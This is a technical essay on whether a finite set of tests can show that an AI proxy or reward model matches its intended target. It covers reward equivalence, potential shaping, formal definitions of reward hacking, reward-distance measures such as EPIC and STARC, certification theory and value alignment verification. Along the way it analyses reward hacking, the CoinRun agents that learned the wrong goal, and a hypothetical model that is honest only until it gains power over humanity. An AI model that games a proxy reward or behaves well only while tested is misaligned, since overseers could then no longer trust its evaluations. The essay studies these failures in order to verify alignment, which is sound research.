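Infinitely many hypotheses can share a small total probability, so the number of rival functions doesn't show that any of them is likely. This undercuts Arvan's argument that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment because infinitely more misaligned functions fit the data. Suppose a tester is 99% confident that a model will always tell the truth. She divides the other 1% among rules on which it starts lying in a particular year, giving 0.5% to the first year and halving the amount for each year after that. After five years without a lie, infinitely many of these rules remain possible, but their total probability has fallen to about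 0.03%.

Suppose instead that she puts the whole 1% on the rule "tell the truth until you have power over humanity". Five years of tests in which the model has no such power leave that probability at 1%, because both hypotheses predict the same results. This part of Arvan's argument still seems right to me. A good record is evidence against rules that would probably have caused a failure by now, but not against a rule that differs from the intended one only in conditions that the tests never produce. The tester's confidence about such rules has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how developers trained the model.

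The argument is therefore sound if it is read as denying proof, and it also applies to any proxy. Unless we first restrict the rules that the proxy might follow (its hypothesis class), a finite set of tests can't guarantee agreement on the cases it leaves out. Großmann cites a related result by Agarwal that finite observations can't generally certify an alignment property over an open-ended range of inputs, but adds that such limits are worst-case results, so particular systems and properties may still be easy enough to verify.

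### Selection by outcomes

This section has so far treated the record as something a tester reads, but in training the record of scores also shapes the system. Can scores favor one of two properties that always occurred together? Biologists face the same question about natural selection.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between traits that always occur together. He made the case at greatest length in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If every ancestor with a pumping heart had a thumping one, the survivors had both traits, so a list of survivors can't show which was selected for. A breeder could select for pumping by intending to, but evolution has no intentions. A law of nature might determine what would happen to an animal with a silent heart that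 pumped, or a noisy one that didn't. Fodor denied that there are such laws, because whether a trait helps an animal depends so much on the animal's other traits and its surroundings. He concluded that the theory of natural selection can't determine which of two such traits evolution selected for.

Elliott Sober, who devised the machine that sorts triangular wires, had already described a way out in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). His example is a toy, a closed tube divided into levels with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. The tube contains balls of several sizes, each size has its own color, and the smallest balls are green. When a child shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom, but painting a large ball green would not help it fall. Sober says that there was selection *of* green balls, because they got through, but selection *for* small size, because their size is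 what got them through.

Likewise, the heart's pumping kept the animals alive and its noise did not, even if no animal ever had one without the other. Sober's reply seems right to me. The traits differ in what they cause, and a cause can operate in a particular population without a mind behind it or a general law about hearts.

If a grader counts words, training selects for length, even when every long answer in the training data is also correct. The correct answers score well only because they are long. Developers can't learn this from the training scores alone, but they could by examining the grader or giving it a short correct answer.

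Fodor's point still has some force when applied to the rule that produces a model's answers rather than to the answers themselves. Two internal rules that give the same answers to every training question earn the same scores, so which one the network learns must depend on something else, such as which is easier to learn. Franklin and colleagues describe agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. The reward did depend on reaching the coin, so even someone who knew exactly what the scoring selected for could not have inferred from that which rule the agents had learned.

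### Is the target settled beyond the judged cases?

All of this assumes that the target has a definite correct answer for every case. Addition plainly does, at least once we have settled that it is the function we want, but this is less clear for other targets.

Franklin and colleagues write that before the 20th century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check and coincided with the other signs of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for the many "deaths" they cause. People now generally define death as brain death, and may have to revise that definition too if doctors learn to repair brains. Franklin and colleagues think every concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features that can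 stop occurring together, as the signs of death did.

People in 1850 may already have meant by "death" something like the permanent end of a life, in which case surgery only exposed the cases where their proxy was wrong. That reading fits the transplant patient, since nobody in 1850 would have called a man dead while he was walking about. It fits less well with a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working while a ventilator keeps the heart going. People in 1850 had never judged a case like that, and their usage may not have settled it.

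Kripke's own solution to his puzzle, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, has a similar result. On this view, the woman's agreement with our answers in enough test cases is what entitles us to say that she means addition by "+", although we would withdraw the claim if she began answering 5. But where the community has no shared response, there is nothing for her to agree with. George Wilson, who defends a related view, holds that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". Alexander Miller objects that this faces the same sceptical challenge it was meant to avoid.

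Reflection can extend a concept to new cases, but it may not lead to a single result. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes how philosophers revise their judgments about cases and their general principles in light of each other until the two fit together. He notes that philosophers can still disagree about which way of fitting them together to endorse.

If the target is unsettled in this way, "equivalent to the target" needs a new definition. One option is to limit the claim to settled cases. This avoids overclaiming but is of little use to someone who wants to use the proxy on new cases. A more demanding option is to call a complete rule acceptable if it respects the settled verdicts and competent judges could adopt it without making a mistake. The proxy is then equivalent to the target if a single acceptable rule agrees with it on every case, and it is definitely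 wrong about a case only if every acceptable rule gives the opposite verdict.

A proxy can meet one of these two conditions and fail the other. Suppose that the only acceptable rules for death are "the heart has stopped" and "the brain has permanently stopped working", and that a proxy pronounces both the transplant patient and the ventilator patient dead. Each verdict is correct under one of the rules, so neither is definitely wrong. Yet the proxy matches neither rule, because under each rule one of the two patients is alive. Checking verdicts one at a time would not reveal the mismatch.

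Developers can also define the target by a procedure, for example as whatever a named panel would decide after hearing the arguments. The target is then as definite as the panel's decisions would be, and a developer can test agreement by asking the panel. Großmann considers such a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling, to align AI with principles that emerge from a fair process. He finds it more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process.

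Großmann also argues that AI systems can change the values by which people later judge them. If a chatbot trained on the length proxy gets its readers used to long answers, a panel in 2030 may find a short answer unhelpful even though a panel in 2026 would have praised it. Anyone who claims that a proxy matches the panel's judgment of helpfulness therefore has to say which year's panel they mean.

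## When do two reward functions count as the same?

Suppose the target is settled and could even be written down as a reward function. A pass-or-fail proxy matches such a target only if it gives the same verdict on every case. But reward functions give numbers, which people mostly use to choose between ways of behaving, so a proxy can give different numbers from the target and still be just as good. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers, for example, always put two days in the same order, even though their readings almost never match.

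### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where the agent starts and for which state comes next after each action. (The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is what "Markov" refers to.) The reward for a step from state s to state s′ by action a is R(s, a, s′), and it counts γᵗ times as much if it arrives t steps from now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The return of a whole history is

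G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

and J(π) is the average return of a policy π. Every reward function therefore ranks policies, from the highest J to the lowest.

For example, a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen. It starts in the hall, and on each step it either stays where it is or switches rooms. The target gives 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen, and γ is ½. A robot that goes to the kitchen and stays there gets 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. One that switches rooms on every step gets 1 + 0 + ¼ + 0 + … = 4/3, and one that never leaves the hall gets 0. The table adds two proxies for this target.

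| | Target | Shaped proxy | Exit-penalty proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from hall to hall | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Step from hall to kitchen | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Step from kitchen to hall | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Step from kitchen to kitchen | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| **Return from staying in the hall** | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Return from pacing** | 4/3 | −2/3 | −16/3 |
| **Return from going to the kitchen and staying** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

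The shaped proxy differs from the target on all four steps, and even gives less for staying in the kitchen than for staying in the hall. Yet it ranks all policies, not just these three, exactly as the target does. The exit-penalty proxy differs on only one step, but it wrongly ranks pacing below staying in the hall. It would still agree with the target on every step of a log, however long, of a robot that went to the kitchen and stayed there.

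### A ladder of equivalences

In the strictest sense, two reward functions are the same if they give equal numbers on every possible step, but people rarely need this much. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number c multiplies every return by c, and adding a constant k to every step adds k/(1 − γ) to every return, so neither changes how returns are ranked. Adding a constant is harmless only if the task never ends. If the agent can finish early, an extra point per step rewards it for taking longer.

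The shaped proxy comes from a more flexible change called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that it never changes which policies are optimal. Someone picks any number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the table, Φ is 2 for the hall and 6 for the kitchen, so a step from the hall to the kitchen gets an extra ½ × 6 − 2 = 1. The robot gains γΦ(s′) when it arrives in a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on the next step. Rewards on that next step are discounted by a further factor of γ, so the gain and loss cancel. Only the loss of Φ for the starting state remains, and no policy can change where the robot starts, so all three returns fall by exactly 2. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same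 cancellation to show that infinitely many equivalent rewards lie within any distance of a given one, however small.

Designers add such terms to guide an agent that would otherwise take too long to find the reward. Other kinds of hint can lead the agent to the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that went in circles because it got a bonus for progress and no penalty for retreat. The same thing happens to the robot if the designer adds 3 for entering the kitchen and subtracts nothing for leaving. Going there and staying now returns 5, but pacing in and out returns 16/3. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, state that for any added term other than potential shaping, there is some reward function and some set of transition probabilities for which adding the term leaves no previously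 optimal policy optimal.

In tasks that never end, adding a constant k to every reward is a special case of shaping, with the potential equal to k/(γ − 1) in every state. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shaping and scaling together correspond exactly to multiplying the return by a positive number and adding a constant. So the shaped proxy's return over a whole history is related to the target's as Fahrenheit is to Celsius, but its rewards for single steps need not be.

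A weaker form of equivalence holds between two rewards that rank all policies alike in one particular environment. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this happens if and only if one reward can be turned into the other by some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistributing an action's reward among its possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, if a fair coin decides an action's outcome, a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails averages 5, and so does a reward of 1,000 for heads and −990 for tails.

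That equivalence depends on the coin. If it lands heads 51% of the time, the first reward is worth 5.1 and the second 24.9, and a third one that gives −990 for heads and 1,000 for tails is worth −14.9. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Suppose the outcome probabilities for some states and actions differ, even slightly, between training and deployment. For any choice of average values for those states and actions in deployment, there is a reward that gives all of those values and is still equivalent to the target in training. The theorem needs rewards that depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action. Rewards that differ only by shaping and scaling have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, as long as the discount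 factor stays the same. In the terms used earlier for properties, they match over a much wider range of possible situations.

The loosest grade of equivalence requires only that two reward functions have the same optimal policies. The exit-penalty proxy meets this standard, since going to the kitchen and staying there is still best. Gleave and colleagues give an example where this isn't enough. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, then goes to C, the worst of the three. Matching optimal policies may not be enough even in an unchanged environment, because training often stops at a policy that isn't optimal, and then the ranking of the other policies matters.

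How closely a proxy must match its target to be used safely depends on the use, and how precisely data can identify a reward depends on their source. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that demonstrations by an expert who chooses with some randomness determine the reward only up to shaping and changes on steps that the expert never takes. The shaping is harmless, but the changes on untaken steps could include an exit penalty that the demonstrations don't reveal.

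### Ranking single answers and ranking policies

The tests of reward models described earlier count how often the model scores the better of two responses higher. Even a perfect result on every possible pair would not guarantee that the proxy ranks policies as the target does. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the target scores 10, 6 and 0 and the proxy scores 10, 4 and 0. The two agree on all three pairs. A policy that always gives the middle response scores 6 under the target and 4 under the proxy, while one that picks the best or worst response by coin toss averages 5 under both. The first policy is therefore better under the target but worse under the proxy. Such comparisons matter for language models because they usually choose their words with some randomness.

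Judges who make mistakes can supply the missing information about the sizes of the gaps between options. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use a standard model in which a judge picks the better of two options with probability σ(β × the difference in return), where σ is the squashing function from reward-model training and β measures the judge's reliability. With β = ½, the judge picks the 10 over the 6 about 88% of the time and would pick a 10 over a 4 about 95% of the time. Enough repeated comparisons would therefore reveal the sizes of the gaps, whereas a judge who never erred would reveal only the order. This result requires unlimited data and judges who err in exactly this pattern, and they warn that other patterns of error may not reveal the gaps.

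### Unhackable pairs

A proxy might be safe to optimise without ranking policies exactly as the target does. It could leave some of them tied, for instance, so long as it never reversed an order. Skalse and colleagues made this precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

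J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions form an unhackable pair on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the expected return under one reward while lowering it under the other. A reward is trivial if every policy in the set gets the same expected return. A trivial reward forms an unhackable pair with any other reward, but it is useless as a proxy because it never ranks one policy above another.

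"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The target gives 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, at least while the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic above the other two rooms together. A proxy that ignores the relative importance of rooms can also be either hackable or unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

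Even proxies that are safe when the robot's choices are fixed can fail when it can randomize. Suppose the robot can also choose how often to clean a room, and one policy cleans the attic half the time while another cleans the kitchen every time. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen gives these policies ½ and 0, while the target gives them ½ and 1, so the two reward functions rank the policies in opposite orders.

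Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, then either one of them is trivial or they rank all the policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the first possibility, that one reward is constant, but the theorem includes both. It needs the second to cover cases like the kitchen robot, where neither the target nor the shaped proxy is trivial and the two never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

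The reason is geometric. For each state and action, count how often a policy can be expected to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a).

So a policy is a point in a space with one axis for each state and action, and a reward function is a direction in that space, the one in which return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some moves go up by one and down by the other. On a map where one reward rises to the north and the other to the north-east, this is true of any walk that heads between west and north-west. A set of policies with room to move a little in every direction (an open set) must therefore contain a hackable pair. The only exceptions are rewards that have the same direction, which are equivalent,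 and rewards that have none, which are trivial. (Strictly, only the part of a direction along which policies can move counts. Shaping changes the other part.)

Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't rule out reversals, because the policies within a small margin of the best still include an open set. The same is true of nearly deterministic policies. But the theorem concerns whether a reversal exists, not how common reversals are. If two rewards differ in direction by 10°, and small policy changes are equally likely in every direction, only 1 change in 18 raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

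Finite sets of policies are different, because a reward can lose some of the target's distinctions without reversing any. If we rotate the target's direction until two policies it ranks differently first tie, the resulting reward no longer distinguishes them but has not reversed their order. Skalse and colleagues concluded that every target has a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable partner on any finite set that contains two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any non-trivial reward ranks the policies in order along the line, in one direction or the other, so it cannot tie two policies with different visit counts.

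A simplification is an unhackable proxy that keeps all of the target's ties and turns some of its strict preferences into ties. Simplifications are harder to find than unhackable proxies in general. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. There are 24 strict orderings of these policies, and reward functions can produce 12 of them. Each of those 12 can be simplified by tying certain pairs of policies, but tying any three makes all four tie.

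"Unhackable" can be a very strong or very weak claim, depending on the size of the policy set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its learned reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the optimal policy under the learned reward and a reference policy. This usefully guarantees that the first policy is at least as good as the second under the target reward, but it covers only that comparison.

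The theorem's implications for language models are less clear. An open set requires being able to adjust each action's probability in each state separately, but a network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible prompts, so its policies might contain no open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests why this probably offers little protection. It studies agents that train in an inaccurate simulation, where return no longer depends linearly on the inaccurate part, so it replaces the argument about visit counts with one about slopes. If a small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, the two returns rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. The same reasoning applies to changes in a network's parameters. A non-trivial proxy would be safe from small changes only if its slope pointed in the same direction as the target's at every parameter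 setting where neither slope is zero.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy that does badly on the proxy but very well on the target as evidence of hackability, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still think learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deploying it.

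### Measuring the distance between rewards

If exact equivalence is too strict a requirement, it would help to know how far a proxy is from its target. Comparing raw rewards measures this poorly. Over the four steps in the kitchen example, the exit-penalty proxy has a higher correlation with the target (0.65) than the shaped proxy does (0.60), even though the exit-penalty proxy ranks policies wrongly.

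Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes the harmless differences first. It replaces each reward function by a canonical version,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. The middle terms cancel any potential, and the last one cancels any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. With all states and actions equally likely, the target and the shaped proxy have the same canonical version, −½ for steps that end in the hall and +½ for steps that end in the kitchen. Their distance is 0. The exit-penalty proxy is at a distance of about 0.46.

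A small EPIC distance limits regret, which is how much less return, measured by the target, a policy optimal for the proxy earns than one optimal for the target. But the limit can be very loose. In the kitchen example, it is at least 180 times the distance, while the best and worst policies differ in return by only 2, so the limit is informative only if the distance is below about 0.01.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC compares regret with the size of the rewards and not with what an agent could actually gain or lose. It can also give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies alike. Their STARC distances (for Standardised Reward Comparison) take three steps:

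1. Remove shaping and redistribution among outcomes. One way is to replace each reward by the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it is than what some fixed policy would get on average from the same state.
2. Divide by the size of the result, which removes scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

A STARC distance is 0 if and only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. For other pairs, suppose that someone moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ does at least as well on the proxy. The loss on the target is then at most

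U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where d is the distance, J₁ is return by the target, and U is a constant for the environment. If U were 5 and d were 0.02, no such move could lose more than 10% of the gap between the best and worst policies. There is also a bound in the other direction: for some such move, the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d, with another positive constant L. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Geometrically, a STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two rewards' directions in the space of visit counts. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* asked whether that angle is zero, and STARC measures it.

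In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The STARC distance was harder to estimate in a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. The real distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0, but the estimate was 0.90 because the sampling errors added up instead of cancelling. Nobody could have recognised the two rewards as equivalent from that estimate. The estimates still put the proxies in the expected order, with a reversed reward the furthest away at 1.71.

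Later work has mostly tried to make these distances usable with limited data. EPIC needs rewards for combinations of states and actions that may never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate for these combinations because they lie outside its training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing EPIC's canonical rewards exactly requires access to all transitions, which is feasible only in small environments. It proposes a distance for data that cover few transitions.

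The main obstacle remains that every one of these distances takes two reward functions as inputs, and one of them is the target. The calculation requires the target's reward value for any step sampled, so a few verdicts on familiar cases are not enough. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, accordingly recommends such distances for datasets that contain the true rewards. Researchers have the true rewards in simulations, where they wrote the target themselves. A company that wants its chatbot to be accurate has no formula for accuracy, and if it had one, it could train the chatbot on that instead of a proxy.

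Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and suggest two alternatives. One is to query the target a limited number of times and build a stand-in from the answers. If the stand-in is within ε of the target, then any reward within d of the stand-in is within d + ε of the target. But establishing ε requires showing that the stand-in is close to the target, which is the original problem. The other is to compare learned rewards with each other and trust large clusters more, since several methods arrived at a similar result. This works only to the extent that the methods make different mistakes, because models that share a bias, such as one towards long answers, can also form a cluster.

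## When can a finite set of tests prove equivalence?

A few matching scores can be enough to prove that a proxy matches its target everywhere, if the tester already knows what kind of rule the proxy and the target each follow. The tester doesn't always need a formula for the target.

### Lines and parabolas

Suppose the target and the proxy each turn a number x into a score, and both are polynomials of degree at most d, meaning neither contains a power of x higher than xᵈ. If they agree at d + 1 different values of x, they are the same polynomial. This is because their difference also has degree at most d, and such a polynomial equals zero at no more than d values of x unless it is zero everywhere.

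When d = 1, both graphs are straight lines and two tests are enough. If the target is 2x + 1, a proxy that gives 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1 must also be 2x + 1, because only one straight line passes through two given points. The tester can therefore rely on the proxy's score at x = 1,000,000 without testing it there.

Now suppose the proxy might be a quadratic. Every rule of the form

P(x) = 2x + 1 + c·x(x − 1)

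passes both tests, because the last term is zero at 0 and at 1. At x = 2 the rule gives 5 + 2c, which could be any number. A third test at x = 2 would force c to be zero and eliminate every quadratic rival, but it would leave cubic ones, such as 2x + 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2). The first two test results are the same whether the proxy is a line, a quadratic or a cubic. They prove equivalence only when combined with a limit on the degree, and the tester has to get that limit from somewhere else.

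### Certificates

The same reasoning applies to any kind of rule. Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of rules that the tester assumes contains the proxy. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) calls a set of tests S a certificate if every rule in H that agrees with the target on every case in S also agrees with it on all possible cases.

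Each rival rule h has its own disagreement region D(h), the cases on which it differs from the target. So S is a certificate exactly when

S ∩ D(h) ≠ ∅ for every rival h in H.

If the tests miss the region where a rival disagrees with the target, they can't rule out that rival. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the target is a line, any two test points will distinguish it from every other line. A parabola can cross the target twice, so it may agree with the target at both points. Research on machine teaching uses the same idea. A teacher picks a "teaching set", a set of examples that leaves the target as the only rule the student could believe.

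The size of the smallest certificate depends on the target as well as on the class. For example, with a million possible answers, a class might contain one rule that passes nothing and, for each answer, one rule that passes only that answer. If the target passes only answer 17, a single test on answer 17 certifies it. If the target passes nothing, the tester has to try all million answers, because each of the other rules differs from the target only on the one answer it passes.

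Every finite class H contains at least one rule that can be certified with at most log₂|H| test cases, rounded up, though it may not be the target of interest. Such a rule can be found by choosing a case on which the remaining rules disagree, keeping the smaller of the two groups, and repeating until one rule is left. Each step removes at least half of the remaining rules, which gives the bound, and the chosen cases form a certificate for the last rule because every other rule disagrees with it on at least one of them.

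Tests that don't certify equivalence can still settle some untested cases. Suppose each rule in the class looks at certain positions in a three-bit string and reports whether they contain an odd number of 1s. The verdicts on 110 and 011 determine the verdict on 101, because 101 is the sum of the other two strings when 1 + 1 counts as 0. But two rules fit both verdicts and differ on 100, so the tests don't certify equivalence. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) prove that for linear rules like these, the examples force an answer exactly when the new case is a linear combination of the tested ones. They also show that for finite classes in general, finding the smallest set of examples that forces a given answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

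### Machines with a known number of states

Conformance testing checks whether a device behaves as its specification requires, without looking inside it. Engineers often model the device as a finite-state machine, which reads inputs one at a time and moves between a limited number of internal states. There are infinitely many possible input sequences. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that no finite set of tests is enough on its own because, as with quus, a faulty device could depart from the specification just after the longest test ends. Testers therefore begin with a "fault domain", this field's name for a hypothesis class.

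The classic fault domain contains every machine with at most m states. For this class, a finite test suite does prove equivalence on all infinitely many sequences. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the standard way of building one, the W-method, with a small example. The specification reads strings of the letters a and b and accepts a string if its second-to-last letter is a. This takes four states. Each test string has three parts:

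1. a string that leads to one of the specification's states (nothing, a, aa or ab);
2. at most one further letter;
3. a string that helps to tell the states apart (nothing or a).

The first part visits every state, the second tries the moves out of each state, and the third checks which state the machine ended up in. Joining the parts in every possible way gives 14 different strings of at most four letters. A machine with at most four states that handles these 14 correctly will handle every string correctly.

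If the device might have k extra states, the middle part must include every sequence of up to k + 1 letters. In this example, the suite has 15 × 2ᵏ − 1 strings: 29 for one extra state, 15,359 for ten and more than 16 billion for thirty. More generally, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) puts the number of tests on the order of n²pᵉ⁺¹ when the specification has n states and p possible inputs and the device might have e extra states.

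Vaandrager and Melse doubt that testers can usually justify a small limit on the number of states. Each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double that number, and someone who can't see the program doesn't know how many variables it has. They instead assume that every state of the device can be reached by one of a known set of input sequences followed by at most k more inputs. Machines that meet this condition can have exponentially many extra states. They prove that the test suites from several existing methods, including the W-method, already work for this larger class, so those suites give a stronger guarantee than was previously known. The new assumption can also fail, for example when a device has a hidden function that only a particular 30-digit code unlocks, because no short sequence reaches the states behind that code.

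For some classes, a sufficient set of tests exists but no program can calculate how large it must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) shows that two machines with at most n states are equivalent if they agree on all strings of up to 2n − 2 letters. The paper also considers context-free grammars, which can describe nested patterns such as matched brackets. There are finitely many grammars below any given size, so some length must be enough to distinguish any two that are not equivalent, but no program can calculate a sufficient length for every size.

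The same reasoning applies to other kinds of rule. If a program could calculate a sufficient length for grammars, it could decide whether two grammars are equivalent by comparing them on every string up to that length, but mathematicians have proved that no program can decide this. Conversely, if a program can decide equivalence for some class of rules, it can also find a sufficient length. It lists all pairs of descriptions below the size limit, finds a string for each inequivalent pair on which the two differ, and takes the length of the longest string found.

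For transformers, the networks behind current language models, whether a sufficient length can be computed depends on the precision of their attention calculations. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no sufficient length is computable for transformers with two or more layers if this precision can grow with the input. If the precision is fixed, a sufficient length is computable, but in the worst case it is exponential in the size of the program that describes what the transformer does.

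*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives explicit limits for a simplified fixed-precision transformer. Two such transformers that agree on every string up to length C agree on all strings, where C is the smaller of the values given by two formulas. The first is the binomial coefficient "(rL + v) choose v", where L is the number of layers, v is the vocabulary size and r is a constant that depends on the number format. Even if r were only 1, this formula would give a length of about 10¹¹⁵ for a model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces. The second gives an even larger number for a model with 16-bit numbers and 64-dimensional attention heads. A much shorter length may be enough for a particular pair of models, but the theorem gives no way to find it.

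### A driving test for robots

An agent's behavior can be tested in the same spirit. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, wanted a kind of driving test, a short set of questions that a person could put to any robot to find out whether it is aligned with that person's values. They represent those values by a reward function R on states. Let V(s) be the expected return under R of the robot's policy when it starts in state s, and let V*(s) be the best return that any policy could get from there. The robot is ε-aligned if

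V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

and exactly aligned if ε is zero. This is stricter than doing well on average, because the robot has to act well from states that it would seldom reach.

Checking the definition directly would require examining the robot's behavior in every state. Brown and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the robot is rational, which here means that it has some reward function R′ and takes only actions that are optimal under R′. If OPT(R) is the set of policies that are optimal under R, the robot is sure to be aligned when R′ belongs to the aligned reward set:

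ARS(R) = {R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)}.

Checking that the human's preferred policy is optimal under R′ is not enough, because if R′ is zero in every state, every policy is optimal, however bad.

They also assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same k features of a state. The tester knows the features and the human's weights w, and wants to find out about the robot's weights w′. In each state, the tester compares every action that is optimal under R with every action that is not. For each comparison, the tester calculates how much of every feature the robot would collect after the good action and after the bad one, following the human's optimal policy from then on and discounting later steps. If Δ is the difference between these two lists of totals, the robot's reward is in the aligned set as long as

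w′ · Δ > 0 for every comparison.

In the earlier hall and kitchen example, the features can be "in the hall" and "in the kitchen". With a discount factor of ½, a robot that starts in the hall and goes straight to the kitchen collects 1 unit of hall and 1 of kitchen. If it waits one step first, it collects 1½ of hall and ½ of kitchen. Going straight gives it ½ less hall and ½ more kitchen, so the condition is that the robot gives the kitchen more weight than the hall. Comparing staying in the kitchen with stepping out briefly leads to the same condition. A single question, whether the robot prefers the kitchen, is therefore enough to certify every rational robot whose reward depends only on these two features.

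Brown and colleagues prove that exact verification is possible with any of four kinds of query:

| The tester can ask for | How the answers help | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | The tester checks the condition directly | 1 |
| The robot's reward in a chosen state | The tester solves linear equations for the weights | At most k |
| The long-run return that the robot expects from a state or action | The tester works out the reward in each state from these values, then solves for the weights | At most k(m + 1), if an action can lead to at most m different states |
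| Which of two paths the robot prefers | Each answer excludes some possible weights | A logarithmic number for random pairs of paths |

Very few questions can be enough when they compare well-chosen pairs of paths. One test world is a small island where the goal has a reward of 50, each ordinary square −1 and each water square −50. Two preferences are enough there. The robot must prefer reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and prefer crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

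The tests become less certain when the human can't state a reward function and the tester has to infer it from the human's preferences. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six questions. A test built from real human preferences in a pilot study was 72% accurate.

### Watching what the robot does

If the tester can only observe the robot's actions, no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment, even in a world with few states, because the robot's policy may be random. Suppose in one state the robot takes a good action 99% of the time and a bad one otherwise. It isn't exactly aligned, but it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in that state, and more tests never bring the chance to zero. Assuming the robot is rational doesn't help, because any behavior is rational for a robot whose reward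 is zero everywhere. If the tester knew the policy was deterministic, one observation in each state would be enough, but a language model has a separate state for every possible prompt, which is too many to test.

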